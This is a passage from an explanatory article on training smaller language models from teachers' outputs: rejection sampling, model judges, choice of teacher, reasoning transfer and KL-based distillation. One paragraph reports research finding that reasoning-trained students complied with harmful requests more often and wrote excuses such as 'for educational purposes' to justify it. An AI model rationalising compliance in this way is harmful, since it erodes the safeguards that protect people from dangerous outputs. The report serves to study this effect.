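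Raoof and colleagues found that filtering tasks by the length of GPT-5's answers did help. Keeping the tasks with the longest answers raised the average score over three tests to 17.4 percent, from 14.1 percent with random selection. They treat longer answers as a sign of difficulty, but keeping the tasks with the shortest answers also beat random selection, at 16.0 percent, so difficulty probably explains only part of the gain.

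### Sampling and checking answers

Next, the teacher answers each prompt, often several times. For many of its coding prompts, the Allen Institute had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, write up to 16 answers. GPT-4.1 wrote tests for the programs, and only answers that passed went into the dataset. Sampling many answers and keeping those that pass a check is called rejection sampling.

If the teacher solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct is

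$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A teacher that solves a problem one time in ten has an 81 percent chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. Rejection sampling can therefore produce correct answers to problems that the teacher usually gets wrong. It also fills the data with more answers to easy problems than to hard ones. On average, 16 attempts yield about 14 correct answers if the teacher's success rate is 90 percent but fewer than two if it is 10 percent, so developers may need to limit the number of answers they keep for each prompt.

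Mistakes by the checker, on the other hand, pile up on hard problems. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and also a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The share of wrong answers among those it keeps is then

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{p+f(1-p)}$$

If the checker accepts 5 percent of wrong answers, then 0.6 percent of the answers it keeps are wrong when $p$ is 0.9, and 31 percent when $p$ is 0.1.

Tests written by models do have such gaps. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) list typical faults, such as tests that rerun the solution or check for something the task didn't require. They had a second model review the tests, then ran a reference solution and kept only tasks where it passed. This removes tests that a correct solution fails, but tests that are too lenient can still get through because the reference solution passes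 them too.

For mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known one, but faulty reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. Many solutions also go unchecked. *Olmo 3* describes accuracy checks for code and precise instructions, but for most of the mathematics it mentions only a check that the solution was complete. The K2 Team did not check the solutions in most of its fine-tuning data.

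### When a model is the judge

Many answers can't be checked with a test or against a known solution, so developers use a model to grade them. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 4 translated English documents into twelve Indian languages. Gemma then scored each translation against the original from 0 to 100. Translations that scored at least 75 went into the dataset, and Gemma rewrote and regraded the rest. NVIDIA notes that a model may favour its own translations. It may also miss its own mistakes, since a model that misinterprets a word when translating will probably misinterpret it again when grading.

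Judges also have stylistic preferences. The Allen Institute found that model judges tend to prefer longer answers. When it built pairs of better and worse answers for later training, it kept only chat pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. GPT-4o preferred the chatbot-like answers of a model that failed most of its mathematics problems, which shows that a judge's preferences can be a poor guide to correctness.

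Other filters remove examples with visible traces of the teacher. The Allen Institute removed examples with unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition, mentions of other developers, or reasoning with many Chinese characters or Chinese political values. Before training the 32-billion-parameter model, it removed about 14,600 more examples, including answers in which the model claimed to be something other than Olmo.

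A false claim in fluent prose leaves no such trace, so the student can learn it. One remedy is to give the teacher a reliable source. The Pleias team supplied a Wikipedia passage with each factual question, so that the teacher didn't have to rely on memory. Another is to regenerate old answers with a newer model. For its model without long reasoning, the Allen Institute used GPT-4.1 to replace answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in older datasets.

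### Test questions and the mixture

If the training data contain questions from a benchmark, the student's score on that benchmark means little. The Allen Institute compared eight-token sequences in its training data and test questions, and removed any training example that contained at least half of a test question's sequences. This method finds copies but misses most paraphrases and translations.

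Training can also prepare a student model for a test without including the test's questions. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes using models to write new questions that imitated the training questions published with many benchmarks. Adding them to a late stage of pre-training raised the score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9 percent. On MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge, the score rose only from 64.8 to 66.6 percent. NVIDIA did not use the test questions, but some of the gain may still come from familiarity with the kind of question.

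Developers then decide how much of each kind of data to use. The Allen Institute fine-tuned an older OLMo 2 model on 100,000 reasoning examples, then repeated the training with up to 100,000 examples of one other kind added. The average covers nine tests, four of which are in the table:

| Training data | Average | Precise instructions | Chat | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mixture | 39.2 | 35.7 | 19.0 | 35.4 | 74.6 |
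| With user conversations | 44.2 | 48.8 | 38.5 | 28.7 | 74.0 |
| With precise instructions from invented people | 45.9 | 70.4 | 34.2 | 25.0 | 74.5 |
| With other languages | 41.9 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 30.5 | 74.0 |
| With safety examples | 40.9 | 40.9 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 74.2 |
| With verified solutions from SYNTHETIC-2 | 47.3 | 53.4 | 26.9 | 39.6 | 82.0 |

Every addition raised the average, but all except the last lowered the coding score. The effects in the final model may differ, since it started from a better base model and trained on far more data. Raoof and colleagues also found that mixing task sources helped. Training on their four best gave an average of 18.2 percent, compared with 16.7 for the best alone. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples from their final pipeline, and it averaged 44.8 percent on seven tests of agents. The best earlier model with open data had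 trained on 264,000 examples and averaged 40.9.

### How much of the data is synthetic

Few developers publish the share of synthetic data directly. In the table, the last column is an inference from what they did disclose.

| Year | Model and stage | What the developers disclosed | Likely synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | InstructGPT, fine-tuning | Contractors wrote the answers | None |
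| 2023 | Alpaca, fine-tuning | text-davinci-003 wrote the examples | All |
| 2023 | Phi-1.5, pre-training | Synthetic textbooks dominated the data | Over half |
| 2025 | Olmo 3 reasoning models, fine-tuning | Models wrote the reasoning and answers | Nearly all |
| 2026 | Trinity Large, pre-training | Over 8 trillion synthetic tokens generated, for a mixture of 20 trillion | About 40% if all of it went in |
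| 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, pre-training | Filtered and synthetic web text together made up 49% of the first phase and 38% of the second | Unknown |
| 2026 | Nemotron 3.5, fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning data are "mostly" synthetic | Over half |

Researchers were already training small models using only model-written answers in 2023. Large developers have since adopted the practice, and it has spread to pre-training. The main reason, according to *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), is that public human-written text is running short. The next generation of models may need about ten times as much data as exists, and training repeatedly on the same text stops helping much after a few passes.

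Most synthetic pre-training text is therefore rephrased web text, in which a model rewrites an existing page in another style or format. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion tokens, of which about 6.5 trillion are rephrased web text. *It's All Training* reviews earlier work and reports that models remember a page's content better when trained on rewritten versions than on repeated copies, and that using a model larger than about 3 billion parameters to do the rewriting adds little benefit. A small model may be enough because the page already supplies the facts.

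The Pleias team went furthest and trained models on synthetic text alone. Models wrote its dataset of almost 80 billion tokens from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A model with 600 million parameters trained on this data scored 11 to 17 points higher than models of the same design trained on Wikipedia or on educational documents, even after those models were fine-tuned separately. It did worse than other small models on tests of broad web knowledge, as one would expect from so few sources.

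A developer can generate far more text than its model trains on. NVIDIA generated 2.83 trillion tokens in Indian languages, but the training stage that introduced them used only 10 billion tokens of Indian-language text, some of it written by people. The 40 percent figure for Trinity Large could therefore be too high.

The share is unknown for the leading closed models. *It's All Training* notes that many frontier developers build their own synthetic datasets but don't publish them. Even developers that release their models' weights may disclose little about the data. Raoof and colleagues point out that the DeepSeek-V4 paper has more than 50 pages on the model's design and training but only two paragraphs on this kind of training data.

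### Why the strongest teacher may not be the best

Yang, Tao and colleagues tested whether the teacher that does best on a task also trains the best student. They had four teachers work on computer tasks made from questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. They kept 8,100 successful attempts by each teacher at the same tasks, and fine-tuned two Qwen models on them. They then tested the students on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks. The "checks first" column shows how often the teacher looked at the relevant file or folder before acting on it.

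| Teacher | Teacher's score | Checks first | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 2.5% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 7.3% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 13.4% | 10.5% | 20.6% |

The best students came from the weakest teacher and the worst from the strongest. Claude often finished in fewer than four turns, compared with about seven for DeepSeek. A very capable model can guess correctly what a folder contains and act without looking first. A student that copies this behavior but guesses less well will often fail, whereas the habit of looking first also works on new tasks.

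DeepSeek's advantage as a teacher does not seem to come simply from longer records, which contain more mistakes and recoveries. When Yang, Tao and colleagues compared DeepSeek's longest and shortest successful attempts at the same hard tasks, training on the longest produced slightly worse students. DeepSeek was still the best teacher when they used only tasks that all four teachers had solved without error messages. With DeepSeek as the only teacher, a 32-billion-parameter student scored 14.6 percent after training on attempts with more checking and 11.8 percent after training on attempts with less. One task is worth 1.1 points, so the difference is only two or three tasks. The evidence that checking is the cause is therefore weaker than the evidence that the best solver was the worst teacher.

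The larger student could learn even from failed attempts. It scored 16.1 percent after training on 2,500 of them from DeepSeek, about the same as after training on 8,100 successful attempts from Claude. The smaller student scored only 3.5 percent.

A stronger model isn't always a better teacher outside agent training either. *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024) argued this for ordinary instructions. For reasoning, *OpenThoughts* (2025) compared QwQ-32B with DeepSeek-R1 as teachers. R1 scored 8 to 23 points higher on three hard tests, but students of QwQ-32B outscored students of R1 by 1.9 points in coding and 2.6 in mathematics.

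But weaker teachers are not better in general. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports that R1 was often a poor teacher for a 3-billion-parameter student, but that a 4-billion-parameter teacher could also be a poor choice for a 14-billion-parameter student. Teachers from an unrelated family of models often gave worse results too, perhaps because their way of reasoning was unfamiliar to the student. No simple rule based on size or family predicted the best pairing.

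The length of the reasoning also has to suit the student. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), Kimi K3 was the strongest teacher on a test of using new information in the prompt, scoring 27.0, but its student scored only 19.7, while a middle-ranked teacher's student scored 22.8. K3's student had learned K3's fairly short reasoning but not the ability that made short reasoning sufficient. In a related result, NVIDIA's earlier model stopped improving after about one pass over reasoning by DeepSeek V4 Pro, while its newer model kept improving for several passes over reasoning by K3. NVIDIA suggests that a smaller student needs more practice with such dense reasoning, but the two students also differed in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasoning.

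A more knowledgeable teacher is also more likely to state facts that the student doesn't know, which can teach the student to guess. Imitation also stops helping once the student is good enough. The Allen Institute found that further fine-tuning on reasoning by Qwen3 32B made its own fine-tuned model worse. The same reasoning helped when training contrasted it with much worse reasoning by a tiny Qwen model.

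Researchers look for ways to choose a teacher without training a student for each candidate, which takes a lot of compute. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) has each candidate teacher rephrase a sample of problems, then measures the student's average loss on the rephrased text before any fine-tuning. In its experiments, the teachers whose text gave the lowest loss produced the best students. Harada and colleagues likewise found that datasets with low perplexity help most. But the student would probably have the lowest loss on its own wording, so the method can only help choose among teachers that already solve the problems well.

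## What imitation of a teacher transfers

A student model can learn a teacher's style, its facts or its way of solving problems, but some of these transfer far more easily than others. In 2023, models trained on ChatGPT's answers quickly learned its style and little else. From 2025, developers trained small models on teachers' full reasoning, and these students also became much better at mathematics, coding and science questions.

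### Copying ChatGPT

By early 2023, several developers had fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported quality close to ChatGPT's. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens from about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 from public chat channels.

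About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70 percent of the students' answers as equal or better. But on tests of general knowledge, coding and factual recall, the students did no better than their base models, and more conversations didn't help. The scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, show the pattern:

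| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT question-answer pairs in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Some of the drop in the second row probably comes from format, because the test requires an exact match, so a chatty answer can fail even if it contains the right name. But the students did not improve on the other tests either.

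The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base LLaMA also used a list 13 percent of the time. The student did so 81 percent of the time, nearly as often as ChatGPT itself when it answered again (83 percent). In one example, the student's answer to a technical question had the same layout and confident tone as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expert knowledge can easily miss such errors.

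Larger base models, by contrast, improved the scores steadily. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models would gain more from building better base models than from imitating ChatGPT. They expected broad imitation to work only with enormous and much more varied datasets.

### Training on the teacher's reasoning

ChatGPT's answers in 2023 included at most a short explanation. Before answering, reasoning models write thousands of tokens in which they try an approach, check it and sometimes start again. If the developer publishes this text, a student model can train on all of it.

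*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the first large experiment of this kind. DeepSeek assembled 804,745 examples, about three quarters of them mathematics and coding problems with full reasoning. It obtained the reasoning by rejection sampling and discarded reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. The mathematics examples average about 6,100 tokens and the coding examples about 7,400. The whole set has about 4.3 billion tokens, almost 30 times as many as Gudibande and colleagues used.

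DeepSeek fine-tuned six open Qwen and Llama models on this data, with no reinforcement learning. For comparison, it trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. AIME is an American school competition with 30 problems a year, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
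| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

None of the students matched the teacher. The smallest solved three times as many competition problems as GPT-4o but did much worse than it on science questions and coding.

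Distillation doesn't always beat reinforcement learning by this much. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a similar comparison by the French company Mistral, in which a 24-billion-parameter student averaged 60.7 after distillation and 58.9 after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's comparison also leaves out the computation DeepSeek had already used for reinforcement learning on a far larger model, which its students benefited from.

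In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 1,000 questions with reasoning, chosen for difficulty, variety and quality. The resulting model beat o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, by up to 27 percent on competition mathematics. They could also make it reason for longer by automatically adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to end its reasoning, and it often went on to find and fix a mistake. This raised its AIME 2024 score from 50 to 57 percent, or by two problems. *LIMO: Less is More for Reasoning* (2025) made the same case with a similarly small dataset.

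*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the s1 result as evidence that the ability to reason is latent in the pre-trained weights. That fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, but s1 started from a model that had already been post-trained, so some of the ability may have come from that training. A thousand examples also didn't bring out everything, since DeepSeek's student of the same size, trained on about 800 times as many, solved 73 percent of the same problems.

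### Why the steps help

The problem about donuts, cupcakes and cheesecakes, with its answer of $694, shows what a worked solution adds. A training pair with only the answer pushes the model to jump from the prices straight to 694. If the base model gives that number a probability of 0.001, one training step hardly changes it. A worked solution instead trains the model on 204, 160, 330 and then their sum. The probability of the whole chain of steps $z_1,\dots,z_n$ is the product of the probabilities of the steps:

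$$p(z_1,\dots,z_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid x, z_1,\dots,z_{i-1})$$

If the base model gets each of the four steps right with probability 0.6, it gets all four right 13 percent of the time. Raising each probability to 0.9 increases this to 66 percent, and takes only a few small increases in the probability of tokens that were already likely.

The student also uses more computation to answer a question. A model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so one that answers at once has only a few passes through its layers to finish the calculation, while one that writes out its steps can use each result in the next pass. On a set of 2024 competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8 percent, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7 percent. Extra tokens help much less if they don't build on each other. Taking the most common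 of 64 separate answers raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent.

Long chains of reasoning are also fragile. If each step is right 99 percent of the time, a chain of 100 steps is right only 37 percent of the time. Reasoning that includes checks and corrections gives the student examples of how to recover from such mistakes, which clean solutions lack.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, measured how much a teacher's reasoning adds. They had Qwen3-32B solve 20,480 mathematics problems and kept only the correct solutions. They then fine-tuned one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model on the full text and another on the same text with the reasoning removed, leaving only a step-by-step solution. They trained other copies on short human-written solutions to the same problems, and on reasoning about Countdown, a game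 in which players combine given numbers to reach a target.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Full reasoning and solution | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Solution only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Human-written solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, full reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

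Nearly all of the gain in mathematics came from the exploratory reasoning, and the tidy solutions added very little. Most surprisingly, training on Countdown, a game that involves only simple arithmetic, helped far more with competition mathematics than training on tidy solutions to real mathematics problems. The skills that carried over must have been mostly procedural, such as trying something, checking it and going back. The experiment can't separate the effect of extra training tokens from that of extra thinking at test time, since full reasoning gives the student both.

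*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a reasoning model on ordinary answers that contain no reasoning can unintentionally suppress the reasoning it used to write. One possible remedy it tests is to have another model write the missing reasoning for each answer.

### How much of it is form

A student might still be copying only the look of reasoning. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor’s New Reasoning*, tested this by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on just ten worked solutions, and then on damaged versions of such solutions. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests:

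| Ten training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.8% |
| Correct solutions | 64.0% |
| Well-formed solutions with wrong answers | 62.6% |
| Steps in shuffled order | 52.4% |
| Garbled characters in the text | 51.6% |
| Solutions to other problems | 46.7% |
| Final answers only | 8.3% |

Whether the answers were correct made almost no difference, and even garbled text helped. Increasing the data from ten examples per source to 2,500 brought no further gain. Yang, Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from matching an expected format, not from better reasoning.

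The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. After training on ten correct solutions, the model solved 81 percent of a set of competition problems, and as with the 545-byte program, it must already have had most of that ability. Still, the finished model does have the ability, whatever fine-tuning contributed. Content also mattered somewhat, since shuffling the steps lowered the score by 12 points and using mismatched solutions lowered it by 17. The study also used ordinary step-by-step solutions without self-correction, which are closer to the tidy solutions of Ren and colleagues than to the reasoning that raised their model from 14.7 to 66.0 percent.

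Experiments with long reasoning show that students copy more than its appearance. *OpenThoughts* had found that DeepSeek-R1 solved harder problems than QwQ-32B but was the worse teacher. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, looked for a reason by comparing a later version of R1 with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Both teachers solved the same 500,000 or so mathematics problems, and the team used only correct solutions. These are the students' average scores on five mathematics tests:

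| Student | Taught by DeepSeek-R1 | Taught by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

R1 often jumps to a new idea without following the last one through, while gpt-oss tends to pursue one line of deduction. Their students learned the same patterns, and R1's students often got lost in side branches. Longer training and a higher limit on output length did not close the gap between the two groups of students. Deleting random steps from the training data made gpt-oss's students much worse but barely affected R1's, which suggests that many of R1's steps were redundant. Removing the R1 solutions with the most frequent branching raised the average score by up to 3.6 points.

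The students trained on R1's text did worse even though they fitted their training data better, with a loss of 0.2 to 0.3 compared with about 0.6. R1's text contains many more tokens that are almost fully predictable. These lower the average loss, but the student learns little from them. Low loss is therefore a less reliable sign of a good teacher than the earlier comparisons suggested.

Copying a teacher's habits can also make a student perform worse without destroying its underlying skill. The post *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* describes models that became much worse at their tasks after training on another model's outputs. A little training in their original style of reasoning, on unrelated data, restored most of the lost performance. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models had been forced into a style they were bad at using. A student may also copy a habit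 without learning when to use it. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), which compared models with people on six kinds of reasoning task, found that distilled students copied their teachers' wordiness but not their tendency to put more effort into harder problems.

### Does fine-tuning only memorise?

Researchers also disagree about how well supervised fine-tuning prepares models for problems unlike those in the training data. In 2025, Chu and colleagues summed up their results as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), performance on unfamiliar variants of a card game and of navigation tasks kept falling during supervised fine-tuning. Later in 2025, Huan and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning improved performance in mathematics but carried over poorly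 to other subjects.

Ren and colleagues reply that these studies stopped too early or used unsuitable data. Chu and colleagues had trained without long reasoning, and Huan and colleagues for only a few epochs. When Ren and colleagues trained for one epoch, they also found little transfer. Over eight epochs, scores outside mathematics first fell, then recovered and ended above those of the base model. The model's responses became very long during the dip and shorter again as it improved, as if it had learned to write at length before it learned to reason well. The next table compares three schedules with the same number of weight updates:

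| Training of the 14B model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| 20,000 examples, one pass | 48.0% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| 2,500 examples, eight passes | 61.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
| 20,000 examples, eight passes, larger batches | 66.0% | 63.3% | 68.9% |

Training repeatedly on a small set worked better than training once on a large one, which is evidence against the idea that repetition mainly causes memorisation. Clear signs of overfitting appeared only with 16 epochs at a high learning rate that never decreased.

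Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons gave reinforcement learning more data than fine-tuning. Their reinforcement learning run used eight attempts by the model for each problem, whereas fine-tuning usually gets one correct solution. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of task. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8 percent, and fine-tuning on one solution per problem scored lower than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on as many correct solutions as the reinforcement learning run had produced, about 39,000, nearly matched it. Adding 98,000 attempts with wrong answers made the two equal, perhaps because many of the steps in those attempts were still correct. Fine-tuning on a mixture in which a tenth of the solutions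 came from a stronger model did slightly better than reinforcement learning.

This is good evidence that the data matter more than the choice between the two methods. It doesn't show that fine-tuning can replace reinforcement learning, because most of the solutions came from the model that Hou and colleagues had already trained by reinforcement learning. Their measure of transfer also depends partly on whether the model's answers are in the expected format. One fine-tuned model scored 1.1 percent on MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options and guessing would score about 10 percent, so the scoring program must have failed to recognise most of its answers.

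Training on a teacher's data can also have harmful effects beyond what the data covers. After Ren and colleagues trained models on full mathematical reasoning, the models complied with harmful requests far more often. Their reasoning included excuses for complying, such as that a request was "for educational purposes". Such excuses appeared in 67 percent of responses, compared with 31 percent after training on the same solutions without the reasoning and 6 percent in the base model. A model that learns to work around obstacles may also learn to work around its own tendency to refuse.

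### Where transfer stops

How much a student gains depends partly on its size. With identical data and training, Ren and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model improved in almost every area, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models improved less, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse, even in mathematics. The smallest model kept writing very long responses, so it seems to have stayed in the phase where a student copies the length of the teacher's responses but not the reasoning. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes checking before training whether a student can benefit from a correct solution, by giving it the first part and counting how often it can finish the rest. If it rarely can, even a flawless solution may be of little use to it.

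Size doesn't make up for a lack of knowledge. InternLM2.5, with 20 billion parameters, started out weaker at mathematics than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training on Countdown raised its score on a set of competition problems only from 53.7 to 54.5 percent, while the Qwen model's rose from 77.8 to 91.5. Training on the ten worked solutions of Yang, Huang and colleagues raised their Qwen model's average over six tests by 23 points, but it raised the average of a DeepSeek mathematics model of the same size by only 0.3. The DeepSeek model could learn, but it needed far more than ten examples. Its officially fine-tuned version scored 37.8 percent, compared with 9.9 for the base model. Gudibande and colleagues were right that the base model matters, but a good teacher can narrow the gap between base models. Llama-3.1-8B was 20 points behind Qwen2.5-7B after training on R1's solutions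 and only 4 points behind after training on gpt-oss's solutions.

What the training data covers still matters, even when reasoning carries over between subjects. Ren and colleagues trained the same model on 20,000 coding solutions from the OpenThoughts collection. It scored higher on LiveCodeBench than the model trained on mathematics (66.9 percent versus 55.1) but lower on AIME (60.3 versus 66.0). Hou and colleagues had a model label the methods in their mathematics solutions and found 138, most of them rare. Larger datasets contained more of the rare methods, and students trained on them used these methods more often, and solved more problems with them, in subjects other than mathematics.

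## Matching a teacher's probabilities

When a student trains on a teacher's text, it learns only which token the teacher chose at each position. To make that choice, the teacher assigned a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Developers who can run the teacher themselves can use these probabilities too, either as training targets or to score text the student has written.

### Soft targets

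*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the name "distillation" for training a small model to match a large model's probabilities. In one example, an image classifier gives a picture of a BMW a very small probability of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of being a carrot. These probabilities of wrong answers show which things the large model treats as similar, information that the ordinary label "BMW" doesn't include. Hinton and colleagues therefore trained the small model on the whole distribution, which they called soft targets.

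Many of these probabilities are too small to affect the loss. A picture of a 2 might have a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the logits by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If 2, 3 and 7 were the only options, a temperature of 20 would turn their probabilities into about 0.54, 0.27 and 0.19. The student trains at the same temperature, then returns to a temperature of 1. Apart from a factor of $1/T$, the gradient for each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. This is the same formula as for ordinary labels, with the teacher's probability in place of the 0 or 1.

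On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also trained on the large network's soft targets, it made 74. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because the smaller network had no protection against overfitting when it trained without the soft targets. Hinton and colleagues also removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images, so it could learn about 3s only from the probability the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits. It still recognised 87 percent of the 3s in the test, and 98.6 percent after they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely.

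### Whole sentences from the teacher

A language model makes a choice of this kind at every token, so a student can match the teacher's probabilities at each position of an existing text. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) tried this for translation and compared it with a simpler method, in which the teacher translates every source sentence in the training set and the student trains on these translations instead of the human ones. The teacher used beam search, which keeps several promising partial translations at each step and returns the most probable full translation it finds.

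The table shows BLEU scores for English to German. The greedy column is for models that simply took the most probable word each time.

| Model | Parameters | Greedy | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 221 million | 17.7 | 19.5 |
| Student, human translations | 84 million | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Student, human translations and the teacher's word probabilities | 84 million | 15.4 | 17.7 |
| Student, the teacher's translations | 84 million | 18.9 | 19.0 |

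With greedy choices, the student trained on the teacher's translations came close to the teacher's best score and ran ten times faster. But it became worse at predicting human translations, and its perplexity rose from 8.2 to 22.7. On average, its greedy translation had 16.9 percent of the total probability, up from 0.9 percent. Kim and Rush suggest that a small model does better by learning one good translation of each sentence than by spreading its capacity over all possible ones.

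### What sampled text teaches

Developers now usually sample the teacher's answers instead of searching for the most probable one. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the teacher gives the whole answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ the student's probability for the same answer. The average fine-tuning loss over sampled answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\,[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)] = -\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

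Subtracting and adding $\sum_y q \log q$ splits this into two parts:

$$-\sum_y q\log q \;+\; \sum_y q\log\frac{q}{p_\theta} \;=\; H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

$H(q)$ is the teacher's entropy, which measures how varied its answers are. Training the student can't change it, so any fall in the average loss lowers the forward KL divergence by the same amount. The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the loss on the left is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning. The procedure doesn't require knowing the teacher's probabilities, because likely answers appear more often in the data.

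Training on sampled text and training on soft targets, the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, both move the student towards the teacher's distribution, but on the same text soft targets give a less noisy signal. If the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, each sampled text pushes the student towards just one of them, and only the average over many samples matches the teacher. A soft target contains all three probabilities. However, using soft targets requires access to the teacher's probabilities and normally a shared vocabulary, while text can come from any model.

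In practice, training on a teacher's answers only approximately minimizes the forward KL. With rejection sampling, the student moves towards the distribution of answers that pass the check, which may differ a lot from the teacher's distribution. Training repeatedly on one answer per prompt can also make the student fit that answer instead of the distribution it was sampled from.

### Two orders, two students

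The order of the KL divergence matters when a student is too small to copy its teacher perfectly. Suppose the teacher has two good ways to begin an answer, A and B, and almost never begins with C, which leads to a false one:

| | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread student | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| One-choice student | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

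The spread student has the lower forward KL, and the one-choice student has the lower reverse KL. The one-choice student's forward KL is high because it gives B so little probability, which contributes $0.49\log(0.49/0.02) \approx 1.57$ before the other terms reduce the total. The spread student's reverse KL is high because of C, which contributes $0.33\log(0.33/0.02) \approx 0.93$. The spread student would begin a false answer a third of the time, while the one-choice student would rarely do so but would almost never use B.

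Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, found this trade-off in real models. As they moved from forward to reverse KL, the students' answers became less varied but often better. The choice of divergence made less difference at lower sampling temperatures, and the best choice depended on the task.

### How errors build up

A student trained only on a teacher's text gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, so one mistake makes another more likely.

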